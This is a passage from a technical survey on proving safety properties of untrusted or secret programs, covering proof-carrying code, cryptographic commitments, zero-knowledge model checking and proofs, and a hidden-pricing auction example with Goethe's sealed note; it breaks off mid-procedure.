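Using a proof takes more time at the start, so it saves time overall only if the filter runs often enough. For the TCP filter, total time including validation fell below that of the Berkeley Packet Filter after 1,200 packets, Modula-3 after 10,500, and software fault isolation after 28,000. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so 28,000 packets took about 28 seconds to arrive.

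### Where the proofs come from

Loops make it much harder to find a proof. The generator cannot work backwards through a loop an unlimited number of times, so the supplier has to provide a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every iteration. Necula and Lee wrote the invariant by hand for a 39-instruction routine that computes a checksum for packet headers. The routine ran twice as fast as the kernel's standard version, and the validator took 3.6 milliseconds. They thought the main obstacle to automatic proofs was finding invariants for general assembly programs.

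Proofs can also grow exponentially with the length of the program, particularly in long sequences of branches without loops. None of their examples had this problem. Adding invariants in the middle of such a sequence can help by dividing the proof into smaller parts.

The supplier can also change the program to make the proof easier. If it is hard to prove that an index always stays within an array, the supplier can insert a check before the access, and the proof becomes easy. Necula and Lee similarly added software fault isolation checks to filters and proved that the resulting filters were safe. With such a proof, the kernel does not need to trust the tool that inserted the checks.

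For larger programs, Necula expected compilers to produce the proofs. In a type-safe language, the compiler has already established that the source program uses memory correctly, and it can carry this argument along as it translates the code. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, an essay by a former doctoral student of Necula's, distinguishes such a certifying compiler, which delivers a new proof with each program for the checker to validate, from a certified compiler, which comes with a single proof that it always translates correctly. That single proof helps a checker only if there is also reason to believe that the supplier used that compiler on a source program with the property.

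Compilers can only produce proofs of what the source language guarantees, mainly type and memory safety. Sekar and colleagues argued in 2003 that practical difficulties had largely confined proof-carrying code to these properties, whereas most users' policies concern files and networks.

### Foundational proof-carrying code

The original design requires trust in the generator and the proof rules. An error in either could lead the checker to accept an unsafe program with a valid proof. *A Semantic Model of Types and Machine Instructions for Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel and Felty, 2000) reduces the trusted base by moving most of the generator and rules into the proof.

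They describe what each machine instruction does in the logic itself, so that no separate generator is needed. Their first example is a program for an imaginary machine, and it consists of the hexadecimal numbers 2210 and 4070 at addresses 100 and 101. According to the definitions in the logic, 2210 means "load into register 2 the word at the address in register 1", and 4070 means "jump to the address in register 7". The supplier proves that the program is safe with an inductive invariant:

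- at address 100, register 1 holds a readable address and register 7 holds a valid return address;
- at address 101, register 7 still holds a valid return address;
- the two numbers are still in memory at all times.

The last part is necessary because a program on this machine could overwrite itself.

Appel and Felty treat types in the same way. Necula's system for the language ML has a built-in rule that a pair of values occupies two neighbouring readable words. The checker must trust this rule, and every supplier must store pairs that way. Appel and Felty instead define pairs in the logic and prove the rule as a theorem. Suppliers can then use different languages and compilers and prove the rules for their own types, without any change to the checker's software. The proofs become more complicated, but a supplier's error can only lead to a rejected proof, whereas an error in the checker's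 software can let an unsafe program through. Their method did not yet cover programs that update existing data structures.

*Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) aims for the smallest possible set of axioms, the simplest verifier and the smallest runtime system. In the system described in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, the trusted code consists of a definition of safety and a small C program that checks proofs and then loads and runs the delivered code. The paper argues for keeping the checking software short by citing an investigation of the first web browsers that could run Java, which found an average of one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines.

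One can also keep the generator and prove it correct. In *Prototyping Proof Carrying Code*, Wildmoser, Nipkow and colleagues did this with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Their generator works with different programming languages and policies, and they demonstrated it on a simple assembly language with a policy against arithmetic overflow.

### Sending an analysis result instead of a proof

In *Abstraction-Carrying Code*, Albert, Puebla and Hermenegildo use the output of an automatic program analysis as the certificate. The analysis runs the program on descriptions of values, such as "a list of numbers", instead of particular values, and produces a table that describes what each procedure can receive and return.

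One of their examples is a program that receives a list of numbers and opens a file for each. The policy allows only file names that consist of "/tmp/" followed by letters and digits. The analysis finds that every name is "/tmp/" followed by digits, which is a special case of what the policy allows.

The analyser computes the table by going through the program repeatedly and updating the entries until they stop changing. The checker's tool starts with the finished table, goes through the program once, and rejects the certificate if any entry is wrong. The table is therefore a kind of inductive invariant.

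As with the model in model-carrying code, the checker can compare the table with a policy that the supplier never saw. If the table implies that policy, no new certificate is needed. With a single pass over the program, the checker can establish that it stays within the table, so no monitor is needed, unlike in model-carrying code.

On twenty benchmark programs, checking was 1.6 times faster than the full analysis overall, and the certificate was 1.44 times as large as the source code. The speed gain is small, and even the slowest analysis took less than 1.5 seconds. The stronger argument for the method is that the checker can trust a simpler tool, although that tool still relies on the operations that combine and compare descriptions. Albert and colleagues tested a version that works on source code, so the supplier has to disclose more than a binary. They state that the method can also be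 applied to bytecode.

### Later uses

The most familiar descendants of these ideas check types. In a textbook chapter on proof-carrying code, Necula describes the bytecode verifiers of Java and Microsoft's .NET as one extreme of the approach, because they rely on type declarations that come with the untrusted code. A version of Java for small devices also requires the code to come with loop invariants, which make verification simpler and faster.

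Linux instead accepts kernel extensions without a proof. In its eBPF system, which grew out of the Berkeley Packet Filter, a verifier in the kernel analyses each extension by symbolic execution, following the paths through the program with symbols in place of particular values. *Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the verifier rejects some safe extensions because its rules differ from what developers expect of the language they write in. The verifier also grew from about 7,300 lines of code in 2019 to about 17,900 in 2023. With proof-carrying code, developers could prove to the kernel that their extensions are safe, and the kernel would need only a small proof checker, but someone would have to produce a proof for every extension.

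*Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* proposes a new use for proof-carrying code, in which AI agents that do not trust each other exchange code with proofs that it is safe. The essay does not present a working system. It warns that a proof of the wrong property can be worse than no proof, because it creates a false sense of security.

### What each side discloses

All of these methods give the checker a copy of the program, so a supplier who needs real secrecy cannot use them. Machine code is hard to read, but a determined reader can work out what it does, as the seven-instruction example shows.

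These methods differ in what else they disclose. A model in the style of Sekar and colleagues shows which files and network addresses the program uses and in what order, and its states correspond to places in the code. The checker can keep its policy private. In proof-carrying code, the checker has to publish the policy before the supplier can write a proof. The proof does not include the source code, but its loop invariants reveal part of why the program works, which can help someone reverse-engineer it. Foundational proofs may also reveal how the supplier's compiler represents data. With abstraction-carrying code, the checker can again keep its policy private, but in the tested version the supplier discloses the source code.

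### Choosing between enforcement and proof

Enforcement is the right choice if P is a safety property, the monitor can intercept all the relevant events, and the checker can tolerate a stop at any point in the run. If any of these conditions fails, the checker should ask for a proof and refuse to run the program without one. A document viewer that must not send private files over the network meets all three. Code that runs inside a kernel fails the second condition if the monitor intercepts only system calls, and a program that controls a machine in motion may fail the third.

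If all three conditions hold and a proof is also available, the choice between enforcing the property and validating the proof depends on which takes less time. The break-even number of events is the time it takes to validate the proof divided by the time that the monitor or the inserted checks would add to each event. For the TCP filter, validation took 1.71 milliseconds, and avoiding software fault isolation saved that much time after 28,000 packets, so the inserted checks added about 0.06 microseconds per packet. If a program handles fewer events than the break-even number, enforcement takes less time, even before counting the supplier's work on the proof.

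If only part of the program is hard to verify, the supplier can add run-time checks to that part and prove that the program with these checks satisfies P. The checker then has to accept that the program may stop at those checks, but only there, and can find out in advance where they are.

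## Proving a property of a program that stays secret

If the supplier keeps even the binary secret, the checker can't intercept the program's system calls or compute a formula from its code. The supplier can instead use a cryptographic commitment to fix which program its claim is about, and a zero-knowledge proof to establish the claim without revealing the program.

### Commitments

To commit to a value, the supplier combines it with a random number and publishes the result, called the commitment. The supplier can later open the commitment by revealing the value and the random number, and anyone can then check it by repeating the calculation. The scheme is hiding if the commitment reveals nothing about the value. It is binding if the supplier cannot feasibly open the commitment to a different value.

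One of Berrang and colleagues' schemes uses Pedersen commitments. The commitment to a value v with random number r is gᵛhʳ, where g and h are public. As a small example, let g = 2 and h = 3, and keep only the remainder after division by 23. The powers of 2 and of 3 then repeat after eleven steps, so v and r range from 0 to 10. A supplier who commits to 5 with r = 7 publishes 18, the remainder of 2⁵ × 3⁷. But 2² × 3⁶ also leaves 18, and every value from 0 to 10 has exactly one r that does. The checker therefore learns nothing about the value, however much computing power it has.

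For the same reason, a supplier who finds r = 6 can open the commitment to 2 instead of 5. Trial and error is enough to find this value when the numbers are this small, but with 255-bit numbers the supplier would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem, which means working out an exponent from the resulting power. Nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer.

The random number is essential when there are few possible values. A program with four states has 16 possible steps from one state to another, so there are only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible sets of steps. Without the random number, a checker could compute the commitment for each set and see which one matches.

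Pedersen commitments also let the checker add hidden values without learning them, because multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

*ZK-SecreC* (Bogdanov, Jääger and colleagues, 2022) describes the statement in a zero-knowledge proof as a relation between an instance, which both sides know, and a witness, which only the supplier knows. In one of its examples, the instance is a large number z, and the supplier claims to know a factor other than 1 and z. If z is 91, the witness consists of 7 and 13. The relation requires that their product is 91 and both are smaller than 91, which excludes 1 × 91.

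One of the first practical uses was identification, where a client proves that it knows the secret exponent behind a public number. The standard protocol is short enough to illustrate with the small numbers used above. Everyone knows the number 9, and the supplier knows that x = 5 satisfies 2ˣ = 9 (again as a remainder after division by 23).

1. The supplier picks a random number k, say 4, and sends t = 2⁴ = 16.
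2. The checker replies with a random challenge e from 0 to 10, say 3.
3. The supplier sends s = k + ex = 4 + 15 = 19. Exponents repeat after eleven steps, so this is the same as 8.
4. The checker confirms that 2ˢ equals t × 9ᵉ. Both leave the remainder 3.

A supplier who could answer two different challenges for the same t could subtract one answer from the other and work out x. Someone who does not know x can therefore prepare for at most one challenge. The chance of guessing the right one is 1 in 11 here, and negligible with 255-bit numbers.

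The checker learns nothing about x, because it could have produced such a record itself by picking e and s at random and then calculating the t that fits. The supplier can also replace the checker's live reply by computing e as a hash of t, a scrambled value that nobody can predict before choosing t. The proof then becomes a file that anyone can check later.

Zero-knowledge proofs exist for every statement with a witness that a computer can check efficiently, so a supplier could in principle run any certificate checker inside one. *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge* (Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues, 2022) describes the generic constructions as too slow for this, so researchers design protocols for particular kinds of certificate.

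### Model checking in zero knowledge

Berrang and colleagues hide the program's starting states and its transition relation (the set of steps it can take from one state to the next). The list of conceivable states, the property and the certificate are public.

The certificate has two parts. One is an automaton for runs that violate the property. It has some marked arrows, and a run violates the property if the automaton can follow it through marked arrows infinitely often. The other part is a ranking function that gives an upper bound on the number of marked arrows still to come. Unlike the ranking functions in the printing example, it can be infinite for states that the program never reaches, and it has to fall only at marked arrows. The certificate is valid if three conditions hold:

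- every starting state has a finite rank;
- no step from a state with a finite rank raises the rank;
- every step that follows a marked arrow from a state with a finite rank lowers the rank.

Suppose the secret program has a counter that can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the property is that the counter must not stay nonzero forever. The automaton starts in the state Free, where it can follow any step, and it may move to the state Stuck at any time. In Stuck it can continue only while the counter is nonzero, by taking the marked arrow from Stuck back to itself. If the counter eventually stays nonzero forever, the automaton can remain in Free until that point, then move to Stuck and loop there forever.

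The supplier sets the rank to 3 everywhere in Free and to the counter's value in Stuck. No starting state has an infinite rank, and moving from Free to Stuck never raises the rank. The only remaining requirement is that every step from a nonzero value lowers the counter.

| Counter now | Next values that fit the certificate | Next values that break it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | none |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 2, 3 |
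| 2 | 0, 1 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 3 |

Six of the 16 ordered pairs break the certificate. Both sides can list these six using only public information. The supplier then has to prove that its secret program contains none of them.

It does this with a polynomial. Give the step from s to s′ the number 4s + s′, so that the 16 pairs have the numbers 0 to 15. Suppose the program counts down from 3 to 0 and starts again. Its four steps have the numbers 14, 9, 4 and 3. The supplier constructs a polynomial p that is 1 at these four numbers and 0 at the other twelve, and commits to it. The forbidden pairs have the numbers 5, 6, 7, 10, 11 and 15, and p is zero at all of them exactly when there is a polynomial q such that

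p(x) = (x − 5)(x − 6)(x − 7)(x − 10)(x − 11)(x − 15) · q(x).

The supplier also commits to q, and the checker tests the equation at a single point that neither of them knows. A trusted setup has to generate this point. If the program could stay at 2 forever, p would be 1 at 10, the division would leave a remainder, and no suitable q would exist. The starting states have their own polynomial, which must be zero at every state with an infinite rank. Each of these proofs consists of two group elements, however many states the program has.

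### Two kinds of soundness

An accepted proof establishes the property only if both the certificate and the protocol are sound. The certificate is sound because finite ranks are natural numbers, so if the three conditions hold, no run can keep passing through marked arrows forever. The protocol is sound because a supplier cannot feasibly make the checker accept a polynomial that fails the test.

The certificate's rules and the zero-knowledge proof can each fail while the other holds. If the designers had allowed fractions as ranks, a program could meet all three conditions and never reach the good event, because fractions can keep decreasing forever. The supplier could then give a flawless zero-knowledge proof that the certificate is valid, even though the property is false. Conversely, the ranks for the counter are sound, but a supplier who could open the same commitment to different values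 could use those ranks to "prove" the property for a counter that is stuck at 2.

Unlike the certification scheme (see the first section), the protocol is also complete, because an honest supplier with a valid certificate can always convince the checker.

### What the certificate gives away

If we draw an arrow for each of the ten pairs that fit the certificate, we get a state diagram with the same four states as the program. This diagram is a model M in the sense of the earlier sections. The checker can confirm policy satisfaction, meaning that every run M allows satisfies the property, from public information. The zero-knowledge proof shows that every step of the program behind the commitment is one of the ten, which establishes model safety and makes the public certificate a coarse model of the secret program.

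In the example, the checker learns that six of the 16 possible steps are missing. This leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of the 65,536 possible sets of steps. The checker also learns that if the program can continue from 1, it goes to 0. And it learns that the counter never takes more than three steps to return to 0, although the property only ruled out staying nonzero forever.

The supplier can influence how much it discloses. Suppose its program returns to 0 immediately from every other value. A natural certificate gives rank 1 to all three nonzero values, which means each can only be followed by 0. This certificate rules out nine pairs, so the checker learns what the program does at 1, 2 and 3. If the supplier instead uses the counter's value as the rank, the proof still works but rules out only six pairs.

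Further proofs about the same commitment narrow the possibilities. If the supplier also proves that the counter never stays at 0 forever, the checker learns that the step from 0 to 0 is missing, and 512 sets remain. At the extreme, the property or certificate determines the whole program, so the checker can reconstruct it even if the cryptography is perfect. Berrang and colleagues leave it to the user to choose a property and certificate that reveal little, and say that how to do this systematically is an open problem.

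Their main example is a real protocol in which a computer requests a connection and waits for a reply. If none arrives in time, it sends the request again, up to a total of three attempts. It picks each waiting time at random, at first from 0 to 63, and doubles the range for each new attempt. The property is that the computer never waits forever. While it waits, the public rank is 513 − 256 × done + delay, where "done" counts the earlier attempts and "delay" is the remaining waiting time, an 8-bit number.

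The checker can work out from this formula that the program makes at most three attempts and never waits more than 768 steps in a row. But the ranks would be equally valid for a program that picks every waiting time from 0 to 255, so the certificate does not reveal the ranges the waiting times are picked from. Whether this disclosure is acceptable depends on which the supplier considers valuable, the number of attempts or the way the program picks the waiting times.

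### Programs with too many states to list

Listing all pairs of states soon becomes impractical, because doubling the number of states quadruples the number of pairs. Berrang and colleagues therefore also developed a symbolic scheme, which represents the program by linear inequalities instead of a list of steps. The program must consist of guarded commands, each with a condition for when it applies and a rule for how the variables change. Conditions and rules may only add variables, multiply them by fixed whole numbers and compare the results.

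Suppose a secret program has a counter x with no upper limit. Whenever x is at least 1, the program halves it and rounds down. The rank is again the value of the counter. The supplier has to prove that no step from a nonzero value leaves the counter the same or raises it. If x′ is the next value, these three inequalities must have no common solution:

- 2x′ − x ≤ 0 (secret: the next value is at most half the current one);
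- −x ≤ −1 (secret: the command applies only if x is at least 1);
- x − x′ ≤ 0 (public: the counter does not fall).

Adding the first inequality, the second and twice the third cancels all the variables and leaves 0 ≤ −1, which is impossible, so the inequalities have no common solution. The multipliers 1, 1 and 2 are called a Farkas witness, after a lemma by Julius Farkas. The lemma guarantees that whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution in fractions, some set of non-negative multipliers produces such a contradiction.

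The supplier commits to the secret coefficients and the multipliers, and proves in zero knowledge that the variables cancel and that the right-hand side is negative. It must also prove that the multipliers are small and not negative. The calculation uses remainders after division by a large prime, where −1 is the same as the prime minus 1, so without this extra proof a supplier could use a negative multiplier to derive a false contradiction.

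Some true claims have no Farkas witness. For example, 2y = 1 has no whole-number solution, but it has the fractional solution y = 1/2, so no multipliers can produce a contradiction. The supplier can't prove such a claim with this scheme, but this limitation doesn't let anyone prove a false claim.

An obligation is a claim that some inequalities have no common solution. There is one for every combination of a command, an arrow of the automaton and two pieces of the ranking function, plus some others. The number of obligations, the automaton and the ranking function are all public, so the checker can work out how many commands the program has unless the supplier pads it with duplicates.

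### Folding many obligations into one

A program can have thousands of obligations, and proving the multiplications in each one separately takes a long time. Folding combines them. Suppose three obligations claim that the secret products a₁λ₁, a₂λ₂ and a₃λ₃ have certain values. The supplier chooses public exponents for the weights, for instance 0, 1 and 3, and a hash provides a random number r. The supplier then forms two sums,

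a* = a₁ + r·a₂ + r³·a₃ and λ* = λ₁ + r·λ₂ + r³·λ₃,

and proves a single claim about a*λ*. Multiplied out, this contains the three original products with the weights 1, r² and r⁶. It also contains cross terms such as a₁λ₂, which belong to no obligation. These have the weights r, r³ and r⁴, and the supplier has to commit to them before it learns r.

The exponents must not include three evenly spaced numbers. With 0, 1 and 2, for example, the product a₂λ₂ and the cross terms a₁λ₃ and a₃λ₁ would all have the weight r². A dishonest supplier could then state a false value for a₂λ₂ and cancel the error by misstating the cross terms, whatever the value of r. With 0, 1 and 3, no product shares a weight with a cross term. For the 2,847 obligations in one of the tests below, the chance that a random r fails to expose a false product is less than one in 10⁷⁰.

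The supplier cannot fold the proofs that numbers are small, because a randomly weighted sum of small numbers is a large, random-looking number. It therefore gives a separate proof for each obligation.

### How large a program the prototype can handle

Berrang and colleagues tested both schemes on a cloud machine with 32 processors and 64 GB of memory, with a two-hour limit. Besides the connection protocol, they used DHCP, which a computer uses to request a network address, and a scheduler that gives several processes their turns.

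| Program | States (approx.) | Explicit: listing pairs | Explicit: proving / checking | Obligations | Symbolic: proving / checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection protocol | 390 | 14 s | 2 s / 0.2 s | 260 | 1 min / 10 s |
| DHCP, small | 3,600 | 31 min | 1 min / 38 s | 2,847 | 25 min / 3 min |
| DHCP, large | 2 million (2²⁰·⁹) | not run | not run | 2,847 | 25 min / 3 min |
| Scheduler, 4 processes | 320 | 1 min | 0.7 s / 0.3 s | 13,746 | 68 min / 8 min |
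| Scheduler, 5 processes | 1,200 | 33 min | 12 s / 3 s | 38,427 | out of memory |

The explicit scheme reaches its limit near 2¹² states. With about 6,200 states, listing the pairs took 65 minutes, and the program that generates the proof then ran out of memory. Replacing the Python program that lists the pairs with a faster implementation would probably save time, but the number of pairs would still grow with the square of the number of states.

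The symbolic scheme took the same time for both DHCP models, although one has more than 500 times as many states. The larger model only allows longer waits, which changes some constants in the inequalities but not the number of obligations. The largest model tested had 2²⁰·⁹ states, but the scheme is limited by the number of obligations rather than the number of states. The scheduler with five processes has only about 1,200 states but more than 38,000 obligations, and only the explicit scheme could handle it.

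These programs are small models of well-known protocols. Judging by the results, a supplier could prove a property of a secret design of similar complexity in under half an hour. The results don't show that the method works for ordinary software, which would first have to be written as linear guarded commands and given a ranking function.

### Hiding the proof of a public claim

Several related systems hide the proof and leave the claim public. In ZKUNSAT, a system by Luo and colleagues, the supplier proves that a Boolean formula is unsatisfiable, meaning that no combination of true and false values for its variables makes it true. Such a proof can show that a program is safe. A tool translates the program into a formula whose solutions are the program's possible runs, and adds the condition that something goes wrong. If the combined formula has no solution, no run goes wrong.

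The proof uses a rule called resolution, which combines two statements of the form "this or that" when one contains something that the other denies. In one of their examples, a program adds three one-bit numbers and checks before each addition that the result will not exceed 1. The formula for the first addition includes these four statements:

- the check failed, or the total was 0, or the next number was 0;
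- the check passed, or there was no overflow;
- the total was 1, or there was no overflow;
- the next number was 1, or there was no overflow.

Combining the first statement with each of the others in turn removes one possibility each time and leaves "there was no overflow". The supplier turns each statement into a polynomial and proves each step by multiplying polynomials, much as in the explicit scheme above. The checker learns only the number of steps in the proof and the length of its longest statement.

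Luo and colleagues used ZKUNSAT to check proofs for four Linux and Windows drivers, each in under five minutes. The formulas covered at most 26 passes through each loop, so the proofs don't cover later passes. For programs with floating-point arithmetic, checking took up to about three hours, and it ran out of memory on a proof with 600,000 steps. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) identifies the supplier's memory as the main obstacle to larger proofs.

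Luo and colleagues suggest hiding the proof about a public program so that companies that analyse other people's code can protect their methods. Shen, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge*, doubt that this is worthwhile, because a checker who has the formula can run a solver on it. Luo and colleagues' timings support this doubt. Their floating-point tests used only formulas that a solver could settle within 30 minutes, yet checking the proof in zero knowledge took more than 30 minutes in six of the seven tests that finished. A hidden proof is more useful if it took human insight to find and a solver could not easily replace it.

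Other systems extend the approach to richer languages. *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (2025) adapts the technique to formulas that also contain "for all" and "there exists". *ZK-ProVer* (Ke, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes non-interactive proofs for program verification with Boolean formulas. The zkPi system covers theorems in the proof assistant Lean. *ZKSMT* (Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, 2024) handles formulas that also contain equations and integer arithmetic, and its system is about a thousand times faster than running an ordinary proof checker inside a general zero-knowledge system. Luick and colleagues intend ZKSMT to hide the formula as well as the proof, although Berrang and colleagues group it with the systems for public claims.

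### Why hiding the formula is not enough

Shen and colleagues point out that keeping the formula secret, so that ZKUNSAT can be used on a secret program, makes it easy for the supplier to cheat. The supplier can add two contradictory statements to the formula, such as "x is true" and "x is false". The formula then has no solution, and the supplier can give a valid proof of this, but the proof has nothing to do with the program. Luo and colleagues had already noted that a complete tool would also have to verify that the formula describes the program, and left this for future work.

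Shen and colleagues address the problem for chip designs. A buyer wants to know that a vendor's optimised circuit does the same as a public specification. The combined formula describes both circuits with the same input and adds the condition that their outputs differ. The part describing the vendor's circuit is secret, and the rest is public. The vendor must prove that the whole formula has no solution. It must also prove that the secret part has a solution by itself, which excludes built-in contradictions, and that this part shares only the inputs and outputs with the public part, so that it cannot interfere with the specification. The buyer learns the number of gates and the size of the proof. The method worked for the S-box of the AES cipher, a component that replaces each byte with another.

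A misleading formula can still meet these conditions. Suppose the secret part states that the input is 0 and gives the correct output for 0. This secret part has a solution, it shares only inputs and outputs, and no input makes the two circuits differ, because it allows only the input 0. The buyer therefore also needs to know that the secret part describes a circuit with an output for every input. In the sale that Shen and colleagues describe, the vendor opens the commitment when the buyer pays, so the buyer would discover such a trick then.

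Zero-knowledge model checking has a similar weakness. A supplier can commit to a polynomial that is zero everywhere, which describes a program with no steps. The polynomial is zero at all the forbidden pairs, so the proof is valid, and the property holds trivially because a program with no runs has no bad runs. The supplier cannot later change which program the commitment describes, but the checker still needs a way to connect the commitment to the program that actually runs.

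*Coinductive Proofs of Regular Expression Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (Kolesar, Ali and colleagues, 2025) presents Crêpe, a system for proving that two secret regular expressions, which describe patterns in text, are equivalent. The proof is directly about the secret expressions, so no translation can go wrong. For example, (a\*a)\* and a\* both describe any number of a's, including none. But a program that uses the standard method to match the first pattern against sixty a's followed by a b may have to try more than 2³⁰ possibilities, about a billion, before it finds that the text does not match. Attackers can use such inputs to overload a server. With Crêpe, a supplier can prove that a safe pattern accepts exactly the same texts as the one it replaces without revealing either pattern, which is useful if, for instance, the patterns are used to detect intrusions.

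Kolesar and colleagues tested Crêpe on hundreds of proofs about expressions of 2 to 60 characters, and 84% of the proofs took at most 15 seconds to check. Hiding more information made checking 35% slower in the median case.

| System | Claim | Program or formula | Proof or certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge model checking | every run has the property | secret | public |
| ZKUNSAT | a Boolean formula has no solution | public | secret |
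| Circuit equivalence (Shen and colleagues) | a circuit matches its specification | secret circuit, public specification | secret |
| ZKSMT | a formula with integers always holds | can be secret | secret |
| zkPi | a theorem in Lean is true | public | secret |
| Crêpe | two regular expressions are equivalent | secret | secret |

### When the property is secret too

In all these methods, the supplier knows what it has to prove. A checker that wants to keep the property private can use secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a result without showing each other their inputs. The supplier enters the program, the checker enters the property, and the protocol reveals whether the program has it.

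Berrang and colleagues mention that researchers have built such protocols for model checking in the logic CTL. CTL can express claims about what a program can do, for instance that a reset is always reachable. A joint computation on the program itself can establish such claims, although a coarse model can't, for the reasons given in an earlier section.

The disadvantage is that the two parties have to search together under encryption, instead of checking a certificate that the supplier found beforehand. The order of the steps could reveal the secret data if it depended on them, so the computation can't take the shortcuts that make ordinary tools fast. Luo and colleagues give the example of ppSAT, in which two parties find out whether their private formulas have a common solution. To show that there is none, ppSAT would have to try every combination of values, and each additional variable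 doubles the number of combinations. The supplier could also enter a harmless program instead of the real one, so this approach needs a commitment too.

Luo and colleagues suggest combining the two techniques. A joint computation would insert the checker's secret conditions into the supplier's secret program, and the supplier would then prove in zero knowledge that the program never violates them.

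### Proving that a known program has a flaw

Zero-knowledge proofs can also show that a program lacks a property. If a security analyst finds a flaw in widely used software and publishes the details, attackers can use them. If the analyst tells only the vendor, the vendor may ignore the report. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) lets the analyst prove to everyone that the flaw exists without revealing where it is or how to trigger it. The program is public, and the secret witness is an input that triggers the flaw.

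Proving that a program has a flaw is simpler than proving the claims above, because a single bad run refutes a safety property, so no invariant or ranking function is necessary. Cheesecloth translates a C, C++ or Rust program into instructions for a simple imaginary processor and generates a circuit that checks a run step by step. The circuit accepts if every step is correct and a flaw, such as writing past the end of a memory block, occurs during the run.

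Leaks of secret data are harder to prove, because the proof must compare two runs that differ only in the secret. Security tools usually avoid this comparison by labelling secret data and everything the program computes from it. If labelled data reaches a public output, the tool reports a possible leak. However, a function that returns a secret bit if the bit is true and its opposite if the bit is false always returns "true", so it reveals nothing, yet many tools would report a leak. A developer can tolerate some false alarms, but a proof that a program leaks must not depend on one. Cuéllar and colleagues therefore designed labels that indicate a leak only when there is one, though they miss some leaks.

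Researchers used Cheesecloth to prove that older versions of two graphics libraries, GRIT and FFmpeg, could write past the end of a memory block. They also used it to prove that an older version of the encryption library OpenSSL had the Heartbleed flaw, which let attackers read private data from servers. To handle programs of this size, Cheesecloth reveals some information about which parts of the code are run, so before publishing a proof the analyst has to judge whether that information would help an attacker find the flaw.

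## A full case: a seller who commits to a pricing rule and never reveals it

A mechanism is a rule that turns people's reports about their preferences into an outcome, such as who gets an item and what each person pays. Economists usually assume that the seller publishes the rule. Publishing it lets buyers check it before they bid, and also commits the seller to it, because everyone would notice if the seller broke it later. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) shows how a seller can make the same commitment without ever publishing the rule. In this case the seller is the supplier, the buyer is the checker, and the mechanism is the hidden program A.

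### What a published price reveals

Suppose a seller has one item and believes the most the buyer would pay for it is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 15. At a price of s, the chance of a sale is (16 − s)/16. If the item costs the seller c, the expected profit is (s − c)(16 − s)/16, which is largest when s is as close as possible to (16 + c)/2. A seller with a cost of 6 therefore charges 11.

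A buyer who knows the seller's beliefs about demand can work backwards from a price of 11 to conclude that the cost is between 5 and 7. Canetti and colleagues point out that this cost may be a trade secret. More complex mechanisms can also reveal the size of the seller's inventory, or whether the seller is trying to maximise revenue or the welfare of everyone involved.

### Goethe's sealed note

The seller could instead give the price to a trusted mediator, who compares it with the buyer's bid. Johann Wolfgang von Goethe tried this in January 1797, when he offered his epic poem *Hermann and Dorothea* to the Berlin publisher Vieweg, as Moldovanu and Tietzel (1998) describe in *Goethe's Second-Price Auction*. Goethe gave a sealed note with his price to Karl August Böttiger, the headmaster of the grammar school in Weimar (Canetti and colleagues call him Goethe's lawyer). If Vieweg offered less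 than the price in the note, Goethe would take the note back unopened. If Vieweg offered more, he would pay only that price.

Böttiger's task was to keep the price secret until Vieweg had made his offer, and to prevent Goethe from raising it afterwards. Because Vieweg's offer did not affect what he would pay, his best choice was to offer the full amount the poem was worth to him. Moldovanu and Tietzel think Goethe wanted to learn this amount, since authors did not know publishers' profits.

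Goethe's price was 1,000 talers. Böttiger wrote to Vieweg that Vieweg's bid could not be under 200 Friedrichs d'or, which were worth 1,000 talers, and Vieweg offered exactly that. Goethe received his price, so the leak cost him no revenue, but he never learned how much more Vieweg would have paid. Moldovanu and Tietzel put Vieweg's profit from the first edition at 2,600 talers.

*Goethe's secret reserve price* (Zheng, 2016) offers an explanation for the leak. Goethe knew more than Vieweg about the poem's quality, so his price was a clue to it. Without this clue, Vieweg might have bid too little, even if he would gladly have paid the price after seeing it. Böttiger's leak kept the sale from failing in this way, and a go-between may benefit from a sale. Zheng also constructs a mechanism in which the buyer would not change his bid even if he knew the seller's secret, but it requires the seller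 to pay the buyer a signing bonus.

Cryptography can replace the mediator, so nobody can leak the price. But a sale may still fail if the buyer needs the price to judge the item's quality, which is the problem Zheng describes.

### The property the buyer wants to check

Each player has private information called a type, which in this example is the buyer's value. The mechanism A takes a list t of reported types and produces an outcome A(t), which may be random. Write uᵢ(tᵢ, x) for what player i gains from outcome x if their true type is tᵢ, and E for the average over the mechanism's random choices. Canetti and colleagues concentrate on two requirements:

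- Individual rationality: E[uᵢ(tᵢ, A(t))] ≥ 0 for every player i and every list t. Players who report truthfully do not lose on average by taking part.
- Incentive compatibility: E[uᵢ(tᵢ, A(t))] ≥ E[uᵢ(tᵢ, A(t′))] for every player i and every list t, where t′ is the same list with any false report in place of tᵢ. No player can gain by lying, whatever the others report.

A fixed price of 11 meets both requirements. If the buyer's value is 13, an honest report gains the buyer 2, as does any other report of at least 11, while a report below 11 loses the sale. If the value is 9, an honest report gains 0, and a report of 12 would make the buyer pay 11 for something worth 9.

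Incentive compatibility is a hyperproperty because it depends on comparing the outcome of an honest report with the outcome of a false one. A buyer who sees only the result of one sale therefore cannot tell whether the pricing rule is incentive compatible.

### The hidden price in numbers

The procedure for a single hidden price has three steps. It uses the small numbers from the previous section, so the seller and buyer both know 2 and 3 and keep only remainders after division by 23.

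1. The seller commits to the price. In binary, 11 is 1011. For each 1 the seller publishes a random power of 3, and for each 0 a random power of 2. If the exponents are 4, 7, 2 and 10, the seller publishes 12, 13, 9 and 8, the remainders of 3⁴, 2⁷, 3² and 3¹⁰.
2. The buyer reports a value.
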